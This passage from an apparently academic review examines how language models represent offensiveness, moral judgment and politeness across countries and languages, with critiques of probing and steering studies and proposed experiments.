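Here d is the share of posts on which A and B disagree, m(A) is the mean activation on posts that only A considers hateful, and m(B) is the mean activation on posts that only B considers hateful. The factor of 2 arises because relabeling a post removes it from one average and adds it to the other. For Singapore and South Africa, d is 0.26.

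If the disagreements are random, m(A) and m(B) are nearly equal and the two directions are almost the same, however often the countries disagree. The directions diverge if each country objects to a different kind of post, such as criticism of religion in one and ethnic jokes in the other. If one country is merely stricter, the direction may change little, and changing a probe's threshold would be enough to correct it.

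A comparison of one direction per language misses differences between countries that share a language. The English and Spanish directions could be close together while the directions for two English-speaking countries are further apart. A gap between the English and Spanish directions could also come from the choice of annotators, if they were American for English and Mexican for Spanish.

Offensive speech can also vary between languages within one country. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) analyzed Singaporean comments from 2025 in English, Chinese and Malay, using a language model to label hate. Hateful comments in the three languages differed more in which groups they attacked than in how or why they attacked them. Language partly follows ethnicity in Singapore, so these differences could come from the community rather than the language. Either way, concept directions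 built from such comments could differ between languages because the comments attack different groups.

### Directions for separate countries

No published study appears to have fitted a separate offensiveness direction for each country within one language. The nearest work concerns other concepts. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) averaged activations on questions about social norms to get a vector for each of 75 countries. Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey tended to have similar vectors, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 in three models. Naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country, so an American setting seems to be the models' default.

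*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) describes country directions built by subtracting the mean activation on English sentences about the West from the mean on those about an African country. These directions represent which country a text is about. An offensiveness direction for Nigeria would have to separate texts that Nigerians find offensive from texts they don't, whatever country the texts mention.

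Researchers could start with CREHate and D3CODE, which have separate labels for each country or region. They would compute the activations for each text once, without naming a country, and build one direction from each set of labels. However, with only three to five ratings per text, much of the difference between directions would be noise.

A new study would need at least ten annotators per country for each text, divided at random into two panels. The cosine between the two panels' directions in each country would give the noise floor. The researchers should recruit everyone in the same way, match the samples by age and education, and include the minorities that the texts mention. They should ask annotators for their personal judgments and have them explain what each text means, so that misunderstandings can be analyzed separately.

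Spanish would be a useful second language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark with one main language per country, suggests comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina in future work. With several countries for each of two languages, researchers could compare the differences between countries that share a language with the differences between languages.

The directions should also predict judgments of new texts. If Singapore's direction predicts Singaporean labels better than the American direction does, and the American direction predicts American labels better, the difference between them is more than noise. To test whether the model uses that difference, researchers could name Singapore in the prompt and check whether the model's judgments move toward Singaporean ones on texts where the two countries differ.

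## Moral dilemmas across languages

People in countries that share a language can disagree about the same text. One person may also answer the same moral dilemma differently in different languages. A model whose moral judgment changes with the language of the question could therefore be reflecting a culture, or something more like the effect of reading in a foreign language on people.

### Two findings about people

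*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured how moral preferences differ between countries. Its website showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The site was available in ten languages and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In most places, visitors preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. However, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, such as Japan and Saudi Arabia, than in Western or Latin American ones. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men with a university education, so their answers may not be typical of their countries.

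Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) varied the language instead, in *Your Morals Depend on Language*. In one experiment, 725 native speakers of Spanish or English read two dilemmas, either in their native language or in the other, which they had learned as a foreign language. In the first dilemma, they had to decide whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Eighteen percent of those reading in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those reading in the foreign language. In the second, they had to decide whether to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, and about 80% said they would in either language.

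Spanish speakers using English and English speakers using Spanish both became more willing to push the man. Reminders of the norms of English-speaking countries cannot alone explain this, because Spanish should then have made English speakers less willing. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) later found that using a foreign language makes people less inclined to follow rules such as the one against killing, but does not make them more concerned about the number of lives saved. They attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction.

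A change in judgment between languages is therefore not enough to show that the judgment reflects culture. Language can also bring norms to mind, as it may have done for the Indian bilinguals who worked harder for money in English. To attribute a model's shift to culture, researchers need evidence that its judgments move toward those of the people who speak the language.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

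Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so asking a question in Chinese usually changes the language of both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. One of their dilemmas concerns wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model produced a verdict against the parents when the dilemma and the reasoning were both in English, but a verdict in their favor when both were in Chinese.

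The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, rewritten in the same form. They translated each set into the other language and asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, whether the writer was in the wrong. Nine completed all four combinations of languages. The percentages below, invented to show how the calculation works, represent how often a model finds the writer in the wrong.

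| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 42% | 34% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 40% | 30% |

An ordinary test compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ by 12 points. With all four cells, the effect of the dilemma's language is the average absolute difference between the rows, (2 + 4)/2 = 3 points. The effect of the reasoning language is the average absolute difference between the columns, (8 + 10)/2 = 9 points.

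In the real data, changing the reasoning language moved the rate by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 on the Chinese ones. Changing the dilemma's language moved it by 3.5 and 3.3 points. Li and colleagues describe this as twice the variance, although the figures are average changes in a percentage. The ratio was similar, at 2.3, when they translated with Google Translate instead of a language model.

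On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language and changing the dilemma's language altered roughly equal numbers of verdicts in every model. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language often altered more. But the changes caused by the dilemma's language went in both directions and largely canceled out, as one would expect if small differences in wording decided close cases. The changes caused by the reasoning language had a more consistent direction, with most models more lenient when reasoning in Chinese, so the ratio does not mean that the reasoning language changed twice as many verdicts.

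Several things other than Chinese norms could explain the leniency. The instruction to act as a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese specified a persona as well as a language. Asking for Chinese answers that applied English moral standards reduced the effect but did not remove it. Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often failed to follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese text. When Li and colleagues kept only the models that mostly followed it, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell to 1.6.

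### What matched languages conceal

When a dilemma's verdict differed between the two matched conditions, either manipulation alone would have changed it in about half of the Reddit cases and 41% of the Chinese cases. Developers who only test with the two languages matched cannot identify these cases, or determine whether to work on how the model reads Chinese or on how it reasons in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also found that the relative effects of the reasoning language and the dilemma's language depended on the set of dilemmas. For each model, they divided the number of verdicts that changed with the reasoning language by the number that changed with the dilemma's language, and called a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 balanced. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were balanced on the Reddit dilemmas but fell below 0.8 on the Chinese ones. Testing only on the Reddit dilemmas would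 have missed how sensitive these models were to the language of the Chinese dilemmas.

The count of four changed models out of nine depends heavily on the cutoffs, which the researchers call illustrative. GLM-4.6 counts as changed because its ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73. DeepSeek-R1's ratio fell further, from 1.13 to 0.86, but the model doesn't count as changed because it stayed within the balanced range. The two collections also differ in topic and style, so even a large change between them may not be cultural.

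### Stricter verdicts or different priorities

Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory to test whether the models' priorities changed. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain how innate intuitions that people share could produce virtues that vary between cultures. Its usual foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A revised questionnaire from 2023, the MFQ-2, divides fairness into equality (equal treatment) and proportionality (rewards according to merit), and renames sanctity as purity. Davani and colleagues used these six foundations in their study of offensiveness.

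Five language models rated how far each foundation featured in each dilemma. Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each model and condition:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β(d) × m(d)

Here p is the probability that the model judges the writer to be in the wrong, m(d) is the rating for foundation d, and β(d) is the weight the model gives that foundation. The intercept β₀, which represents how strict the model is overall, varied with the reasoning language, while the order of the weights stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

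If only strictness changes, a new threshold would correct for it, as with uniform item bias. But the priorities can stay in the same order while their weights change, since loyalty could count for twice as much in Chinese as in English and still rank fourth. Li and colleagues also describe individual dilemmas in which the reasoning focuses on equality in English and loyalty in Chinese. Such cases can occur even if average priorities are stable, so they are weak evidence of a separate Chinese moral framework in the model.

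The authority concern combined family and institutional authority, and treating the two separately improved the predictions. The Reddit dilemmas are mostly about families, while the Chinese ones are often about institutions, so authority directions built from the two collections could differ because of topic alone.

There is also little sign that the shift toward leniency brings models closer to Chinese judgments. According to the original labels, the writer is in the wrong in 50% of the Chinese dilemmas. The models judged the writer to be in the wrong in about 30% on average, and most became even more lenient when they read and reasoned in Chinese. The comparison is rough, because the 50% partly reflects how the researchers selected and rewrote the dilemmas. It is impossible to tell how much the two groups differ without Chinese judgments of the Reddit dilemmas and American judgments of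 the Chinese ones.

Li and colleagues note that people also tend to be more lenient in a foreign language. If the models' leniency had a similar cause, it should appear in other languages that a model handles less well, and models trained mainly on Chinese might be more lenient in English. The study covers only two languages, so it cannot separate an effect specific to Chinese from one that any language other than English would produce.

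### Comparing models with local judgments

Researchers disagree about whether models carry English norms into other languages, partly because they disagree about what to measure. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes from studies published in 2024 that models have a systematic Western bias. Other researchers emphasize how much models' answers vary between languages.

Aksoy (2024) gave models the MFQ-2, which measures how strongly people endorse each moral foundation. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025) used dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether actions were permissible. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked them survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion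 are ever justified.

| Study | Languages | Models | Human judgments for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aksoy | 8 | 4, from 2024 or earlier | MFQ-2 scores from several countries |
| *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* | 107 | Several, from 2024 or earlier | Moral Machine decisions |
| Farid and colleagues | 6 | 13 open models, including some from 2026 | Labels from speakers of each language |
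| Vicario and colleagues | The survey languages of each country | GPT-4o-mini, from 2024 | World Values Survey and European Values Study |

Aksoy found considerable variation between languages, which is evidence against a single English standard applied everywhere. But a model's answers can vary widely between languages without following local opinion. Some of the variation may come from the model saying "yes" more readily in some languages.

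One example from the trolley study does seem to fit the human data. Asked whether to save a boy or an elderly person, a model chose the boy in German, saying he had his life ahead of him, and the elderly person in Chinese, citing experience and contributions to society. Moral Machine respondents in Asian countries also showed a weaker preference for the young. However, a single answer is weak evidence, and respondents in most of those countries still favored the young to some degree.

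Farid and colleagues made the most direct comparison with humans, because speakers of each language supplied the labels for one of their datasets. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The quality of the local labels might explain this gap, though translated labels cannot. If Hindi speakers disagreed more with each other, or the balance between the possible answers was different, the score could be lower without any English bias. The models may also be worse at Hindi. Identifying an English norm would require checking whether the models' Hindi answers match the English labels better than the Hindi ones.

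On translated dilemmas, the models predicted Chinese judgments of Chinese situations no better in Chinese than in other languages. The highest score was 0.51, in Russian.

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasoning of their best model, Qwen3.5-27B. Another language model classified this reasoning as mainly utilitarian (concerned with outcomes) in every language except Hindi, where duties were more prominent. They interpret this as a largely shared, Western-oriented way of reasoning. But the similarity may not come from Western influence, since outcomes matter in most moral traditions and the dilemmas may lead people everywhere to weigh them. An expert checked the ratings for only 20 answers in English and 20 in Hindi.

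### Which way the answers move

Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the survey questions in each country's wording and averaged ten answers per question. Where a country's survey used several languages, they weighted each language by its number of respondents. The model's answers varied between languages and matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did.

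Part of this pattern comes from the method. The model was never told the country, so its answers for two countries with the same language could differ only through small variations in wording and sampling, even if the two populations disagree. The missing country information cannot explain why countries with different languages also moved closer together.

The result also varied by topic. GPT-4o-mini almost always condemned tax evasion and bribery in every language, and was stricter than people in most countries. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, its answers varied less than people's and stayed near Western averages. Vicario and colleagues say these answers were more restrictive than local opinion outside the West. This claim is hard to reconcile with answers near Western averages, since people in most non-Western countries are less accepting of these things than Westerners.

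A good fit and a shift in the right direction are different things. Suppose that people in country A rate the acceptability of divorce at 7 out of 10 and people in country B rate it at 3, while a model answers 7 in A's language and 6 in B's. The model has moved toward B's opinion, but by only one of the four points that separate the two countries, and it is still three points too high. Over many questions, the share of the human difference that the model reproduces is

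s = Σ ΔM × ΔH / Σ ΔH²

ΔH is the difference between the two countries' average answers to a question, and ΔM is the difference between the model's answers in their languages. In the example, the share s is (−1 × −4)/16 = 0.25. A model that fully followed local opinion would have a share of 1, and a model that gave the same answers in both languages would have a share of 0. Changes unrelated to local opinion would average out near 0, however large they were. The distances Vicario and colleagues report show that the model's answers differ less between languages than people's do between countries, but not how much of the model's difference follows local opinion.

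Some model preferences change little between languages. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini favored honesty over autonomy in English, Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. This preference could come from an English norm, from a view shared by speakers of all five languages, or from the company's safety training. Distinguishing these explanations would require judgments from speakers of each language.

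Translation complicates all such comparisons. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, note that a literal translation can leave a Korean or Hindi reader with a dilemma set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's. They had a language model adapt long English dilemmas to five other languages and asked native speakers to correct them, for example by replacing Amazon with the Korean company Naver. The adapted dilemmas are more natural, but they no longer match exactly, so a difference in judgment between languages might be due to the changed details.

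### Moral directions in English and Chinese

Models have distinct directions for the moral foundations, at least in English. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) built them from short descriptions of moral violations and used them to change 14 models' answers to the MFQ-2. These directions partly overlap. In the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.26 between foundations, compared with 0.013 between similarly built directions for concepts unrelated to morality. With five foundations, this means a single common direction accounts for about 41% of their total squared length, compared with 20% if they were at right angles. A loyalty vector can therefore work in another language because of this shared moral component, even if the two languages have different concepts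 of loyalty.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, compared English and Chinese directly in Llama-3.1. For each foundation they trained one probe for the virtue and another for the vice, separately in each language, and tested every probe on the other language. They then calculated

δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

For care, δ was about −0.28, so Chinese probes worked much better on English than English probes did on Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese concept of care is broader because it includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence. For the virtue side of sanctity, δ was +0.30, so English probes transferred better. Probes for the vice side of sanctity transferred well both ways.

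The training texts offer a simpler explanation. A language model wrote them around words from two dictionaries of moral terms, one English and one Chinese. The Chinese dictionary puts incorruptibility under loyalty, though in English it would fit more naturally under fairness. Its examples also include party discipline, which has no close counterpart in the English texts. A probe learns these differences from its labels and topics, regardless of the model's own concept. The Chinese probes were also trained on more than twice as many texts as the English ones.

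The Chinese dictionary was designed to capture Chinese moral concepts, so some of its differences from the English one may well be cultural. To find out whether the model represents these cultural differences, researchers could have Chinese and American readers sort the same sentences into moral foundations, then compare probes trained on the two sets of labels.

### Steering moral judgment in another language

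In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer used steering to control how much the details of a dilemma affect a model's answer. They took English dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added an explicit benefit, a vivid description of suffering, or a family tie to the people affected. For each kind of detail, they computed a vector by subtracting the activations for the original dilemma from those for the new version. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector made the model more likely to break the rule, and subtracting it reduced the effect of the extra detail. Sauter and Schirmer left open whether a vector computed from English dilemmas would have the same effect in another language.

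*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction. The researchers built vectors for 12 values that the Chinese government promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had a language model write dilemmas with one option that upheld a value and another that sacrificed it, usually for personal gain. Vectors from the Chinese texts increased support for these values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

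So at least part of a moral direction works across languages, but that part may not be specifically Chinese. Most people would recognize a choice between integrity and personal gain as one between right and wrong, and a vector for general decency could have produced the same result. Even without steering, Qwen3-8B scored 89 to 94 out of 100 for supporting the values in the four languages with full results. The test dilemmas were translations from the same Chinese collection. A useful control would be to steer with the vector for a different value, as Liu and colleagues did with the wrong figures of speech.

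The closest evidence on English vectors comes from Xu, Dong and colleagues, who in 2024 used directions from a model's dominant language to change its responses to harmful requests in other languages. But cultures disagree much less about refusing to explain how to make a bomb than about what a son owes his parents. No later study appears to have tested English vectors on moral dilemmas in other languages.

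Training on moral reasoning also transfers between languages. Lee, Kwon and colleagues found that the benefit correlates more with linguistic similarity than with cultural similarity, which suggests that encoding matters. However, their dilemmas state a character's values and ask what that character would decide. A model can answer correctly by understanding the description, without knowing what people in Korea or Malaysia think, so cultural similarity could have little effect on the results.

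Researchers could test English vectors with the dilemmas from the study by Farid and colleagues, which speakers of each language labeled. They would build one vector from the English speakers' labels and another from the Hindi speakers' labels, using the same Hindi translations for both, then steer the model in Hindi with each. If both vectors changed the model's verdicts but only the one built from Hindi speakers' labels brought them closer to those of new Hindi-speaking judges, the English vector would be able to steer the model in Hindi but would not reflect Hindi speakers' moral norms.

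## Politeness in languages with and without honorifics

Politeness is harder to separate from grammar than moral judgment is, because some languages have honorifics, which are words and endings that express respect or social distance. Speakers of Japanese and Korean can hardly avoid using them.

### One request at three levels

A Japanese speaker can ask someone to wait in at least three ways, all of which translate as "Will you wait?"

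| Typical listener | Japanese | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A close friend | *Matte kureru?* | Plain ending |
| A stranger | *Matte kuremasu ka?* | Polite ending, *-masu* |
| An important client | *Matte kudasaimasu ka?* | Polite ending, and a respectful verb in place of *kureru* |

Japanese grammar requires the speaker to choose between plain and polite verb endings, and convention largely determines which one suits the listener. Other signs of politeness are optional. The speaker can apologize first (*sumimasen ga*) or make the request gentler by asking "Won't you wait?" (*Matte kuremasen ka?*). English speakers have similar options, such as "Would you mind waiting a moment?", but English verb endings do not depend on who is listening.

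A sentence can also show different levels of respect for the listener and for the person spoken about, so "more honorific" is not a single scale. *Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) lists the two kinds of respect as separate dimensions of the Korean verb. For example, a Korean speaker telling a younger brother that their grandmother is eating can use a respectful verb for her and an intimate ending for him.

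*Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) describes six Korean speech styles, four of which depend on social position and two on intimacy. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that models often confuse two polite styles, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, so a model can be polite and still choose the wrong verb ending.

### Face and place

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued in 1978 that politeness everywhere serves to protect "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. A request threatens the listener's face because it imposes on them, and criticism does so because it shows disapproval. As Zhao and Hawkins (2025) explain in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, positive politeness affirms the listener, for example with a compliment, while negative politeness reduces the imposition, for example with hedging.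 Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of a threat as

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in the speaker's culture. A larger W calls for more politeness. Cultures can assign different values, but speakers everywhere make the same kind of calculation.

The linguist Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that much of Japanese politeness comes from speakers observing their place in relation to the listener, rather than from a strategy for protecting face. She called this *wakimae*, or discernment. A remark that it is raining imposes on nobody, but the speaker still has to choose between *ame da* (plain) and *ame desu* (polite). Brown and Levinson can reply that honorifics are negative politeness that has become fixed in the grammar, and that P, the listener's power over the speaker,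 already accounts for rank. Both views expect rank to affect politeness, but they disagree about whether it does so when a remark threatens nobody's face.

If Brown and Levinson are right, politeness directions should have a large part that is shared across languages and represents how well the wording offsets the threat to face. The language-specific part would mostly reflect how each language encodes politeness, along with some differences in how cultures weigh social distance, power and imposition.

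If Ide is right, a politeness direction for Japanese should depend heavily on whether the form fits the relationship. In a simple model, politeness falls as |h − r| grows, where h is the honorific level the speaker uses and r is the level the relationship calls for. The most respectful form would then suit a client but sound cold to a close friend. A direction whose score always rises with h would represent grammar rather than politeness. A shared direction estimated mostly from languages like English could also miss the fit between form and relationship, just as one based only on insults would miss the breach of rank in the two-axis example.

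### What native speakers find polite

Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, collected 5,700 short passages in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese) from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They used only the talk pages of articles that exist in all four languages, so that topics would be similar. Three native speakers rated each passage on a five-point scale from rude to polite.

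The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa to predict the politeness ratings, then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the words that contributed to it. They averaged these values over categories such as apologies. Thanks and apologies raised predicted politeness in all four languages. "Please" raised it strongly in Japanese but did not indicate politeness in the other three. Terms such as "bro" and "mate" lowered it in English and Chinese but raised it in Japanese. Yes/no questions raised it only in English and lowered it most in Chinese.

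Some of these contrasts may come from how each language encodes politeness. The usual Japanese word for "please", *kudasai*, comes from the same respectful verb as *kudasaimasu*, so it partly marks the honorific level of the request. English "please" does not have this grammatical role and can accompany a command, as in one passage that raters found quite rude: "This has been debated to death; please read the archives."

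The result for "bro" and "mate" is less certain. The Japanese word lists came from an expanded machine translation of a Chinese lexicon, and no native speakers checked the final version. The kind of text also matters. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020), which used social media posts in English and Chinese, reached a different conclusion about such terms.

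The contrast for yes/no questions may not reflect a difference in norms, because the passages are not matched across languages. Havaldar and colleagues compare an English question about whether a man was really born in a certain town with a Chinese question about whether an article needs so many pictures. American raters found the English question neutral, and Chinese raters found the Chinese one slightly rude. The Chinese question is a more direct criticism of another editor's work, so American raters might have found it slightly rude too.

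In *PragAlign* (2026), a study of AI help with writing replies, Chinese and Japanese judgments of appropriateness agreed in five of ten matched cases. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the two groups disagree, and wording may explain some of the disagreement.

### How far an English classifier transfers

In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) tested whether a classifier trained on English politeness ratings works in other languages. They took 500 requests in each of nine languages from Wikipedia user talk pages and had three bilingual native speakers rate each one. They trained XLM-RoBERTa on 1,926 English requests, then had it separate the most polite quarter of each language's requests from the least polite quarter. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the classifier reached 0.892 in English.

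| Language | Correlation between raters | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Afrikaans | 0.37 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 0.844 | 0.816 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.840 | 0.848 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.820 | 0.840 |
| Hungarian | 0.52 | 0.812 | 0.800 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Tamil | 0.33 | 0.780 | 0.748 |
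| Russian | 0.51 | 0.668 | 0.688 |

Much of what the classifier learned from English transfers to other languages, and honorifics do not seem to determine how much. The classifier did best in Hindi, where verb endings often have to mark respect, as *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) explains. It did worst in Russian, which has a polite word for "you" but no system of verb endings like Korean's. These comparisons are rough because each language had its own requests and raters.

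Korean raters agreed with each other most, but the classifier still fell well short of them. Korean speakers seem to share a standard that the English data only partly captures. That standard could concern either verb endings or norms. If the classifier relied on Korean verb endings, translating the requests into English should have removed information it used. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or eight of the 250 requests.

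The ratings may also favor English norms. To screen raters, Srinivasan and Choi had them rate requests that a classifier trained on English had scored as very polite or very impolite, and excluded people whose ratings differed greatly from the classifier's. They checked the classifier's predictions with speakers of only four of the languages. In the others, the screening could have removed people whose idea of politeness was different but locally normal.

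The two datasets also give different results for "please". In TyDiP, the word was associated with higher politeness ratings in every language except Spanish, but Havaldar and colleagues found that it did not indicate politeness in English, Spanish or Chinese. TyDiP contains only requests that end in a question, such as "Could you please explain?", while Havaldar and colleagues' dataset also includes commands. A politeness direction built from questions could therefore differ from one built from all kinds of sentences, even in the same language.

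### Politeness in the prompt

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, asked whether models give better answers to polite prompts. Their PLUM collection contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five categories based partly on Brown and Levinson's theory. The prompts range from deferential requests to rude ones such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." The researchers gave each prompt to five models from 2025 or earlier, once with no previous conversation, once after a polite one and once after an impolite one, and collected 22,500 responses. They scored each response by averaging eight automatic measures of quality.

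The category of the prompt had a significant effect only in Spanish, where one kind of rude prompt scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, only the previous conversation mattered, and scores were higher after a polite conversation than after an impolite one. Neither the prompt category nor the previous conversation had a significant effect in Hindi. Mehta and colleagues recommend deferential prompts for Hindi, but these scored highest in only two of the five models.

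They interpret the Spanish result as a sign that models have learned a Spanish preference for assertive speech, but response quality is weak evidence about a model's concept of politeness. A model could recognize rudeness and still answer every prompt equally well. It could also answer a blunt prompt in shorter sentences, which would raise the readability score regardless of what Spanish speakers think of the prompt.

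The measures also depend on language. One is a grammar classifier trained on English. Another is the Flesch readability formula, which was designed for English and subtracts 84.6 points for each additional syllable per word. An increase of 0.3 syllables per word lowers the overall quality score by about 0.03, nearly half the Spanish effect. Longer words could therefore make Spanish answers score lower than English ones, and a change in vocabulary between prompts could be mistaken for an effect of politeness.

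### Formality inside the model

Research on activations has dealt more with formality than with politeness. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied slang in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. They chose words in English, Hebrew and Russian that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, to look for features that were active more often when the word was slang.

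For each language, the researchers ranked the features by this difference and kept the top 100. At layer 20, the three lists together contained 250 different features. Of these, 210 were in only one list and ten were in all three, compared with an average of 0.74 in all three when they shuffled the slang and literal labels. The overlap is therefore small but well above chance. Many of the language-specific features may represent particular words rather than culture, because the Hebrew data used only 18 target words and the Russian data 15.

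The researchers averaged the ten shared features into a steering vector and tested it in nine languages, including six they had not used to find the features. Across those six, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at the strongest formal setting to 0.245 at the strongest informal one. In Japanese, the correlation between steering strength and formality was −0.51, about the same as in English.

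A shared direction can therefore change the register of Japanese text, but the measurement does not show how. The model may have replaced polite endings with plain ones or used more slang. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality, and people checked a sample only in English, Hebrew, Russian and German. The vector may also represent casual writing in general, just as the figurative-language vectors partly represented lively prose.

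Formality is also a poor substitute for politeness, since a formal sentence can be insulting. When Srinivasan and Choi used a classifier trained on English formality to predict politeness, its accuracy was only 0.53 to 0.64.

A politeness direction built from model-written text could also represent hedging more strongly than English speakers' own judgments would justify. Zhao and Hawkins compared English feedback written by people with English feedback written by models from 2024. The models relied too much on negative politeness, which includes hedging, even when people preferred to build rapport.

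### Reading the social situation

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) comes closest to studying honorific norms inside a model. Braun wrote 56 pairs of prompts in which the situation called for different honorific levels, and trained a probe on the activations of TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model from 2025, at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. The probe distinguished the two kinds of situation with an accuracy of 0.96.

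The honorific endings of the reply cannot explain this result, because the model had not yet written the reply. But a probe could score well just by detecting words such as "client" or "friend" in the prompt, rather than a representation of politeness. High probe accuracy can be misleading. In another part of the study, accuracy was 0.95 for indirect refusals, but Braun attributes this to flaws in the test prompts.

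Braun also reports that the model's preferred reply changed with the situation in 93% of the honorific pairs. This contradicts the reported accuracies of 55% in one kind of situation and 34% in the other. If each situation has its own correct reply, a model that switches replies is right both times or wrong both times, so the accuracies could differ by at most seven percentage points, but they differ by 21. If the same reply is correct in both, a model that switches is right exactly once, so the accuracies would have to add up to at least 93%, but their sum is 89%. Even without this inconsistency, the study would provide little evidence about judged politeness, because it has no independent ratings by native speakers.

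### Holding the honorific level fixed

No published study appears to have separated honorific grammar from judged politeness in a model's activations. A test could keep the Japanese sentence the same and change only the situation described before it. For example, the speaker might say *Matte kuremasu ka?* to a close friend, a stranger or the company president. Japanese raters would judge how polite the request is in each situation, and researchers would record the model's activations at the end of the sentence.

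The verb ending is the same in all three situations, so it cannot explain a difference in the activations. If a politeness direction built from ordinary Japanese texts gives the same score each time while the raters' judgments differ, the direction mainly represents grammar. If its scores follow the raters' judgments, it also represents how well the form suits the relationship.

Other comparisons could help distinguish the two theories:

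| What stays the same | What changes | Brown and Levinson predict | Ide's view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the listener | A wait of one minute or one hour | The longer wait makes the request less polite | Little change |
| *Ame da* ("It's raining", plain ending) | Speaking to a friend or the president | Little change, since the remark imposes on nobody | Much less polite to the president |

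The second comparison is less decisive, because Brown and Levinson could say that using a plain ending when speaking to the president itself threatens face. Both theories could also be partly right if imposition and place each affect the ratings.

The descriptions need a control for words such as "president". In some of them, the speaker could mention the president while talking to a friend. If these descriptions also score low on the direction, it is responding to the word rather than to a breach of rank. Korean would allow a further control, because researchers could keep the same verb ending for the listener while changing how much respect the speaker owes the person spoken about.

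The test would need more raters than the existing datasets have. Agreement among the three raters in the study by Havaldar and colleagues was only 0.186 on a scale where 0 is chance. The raters may have disagreed partly because they had to guess the relationship between the editors, so describing the situation should improve agreement.

To compare languages, researchers could have English speakers rate the same situations with the fixed request "Will you wait?" They would build a direction from each language's ratings and use neutral sentences to correct for any rotation between the languages. If the English direction predicted new Japanese ratings as well as the Japanese direction did, most of the original gap between the two languages' politeness directions would be due to encoding. If only the Japanese direction predicted the lower ratings for requests to the president, and the two groups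 of raters disagreed about those requests, the difference would be in the concept.

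## Separating culture from language inside the model

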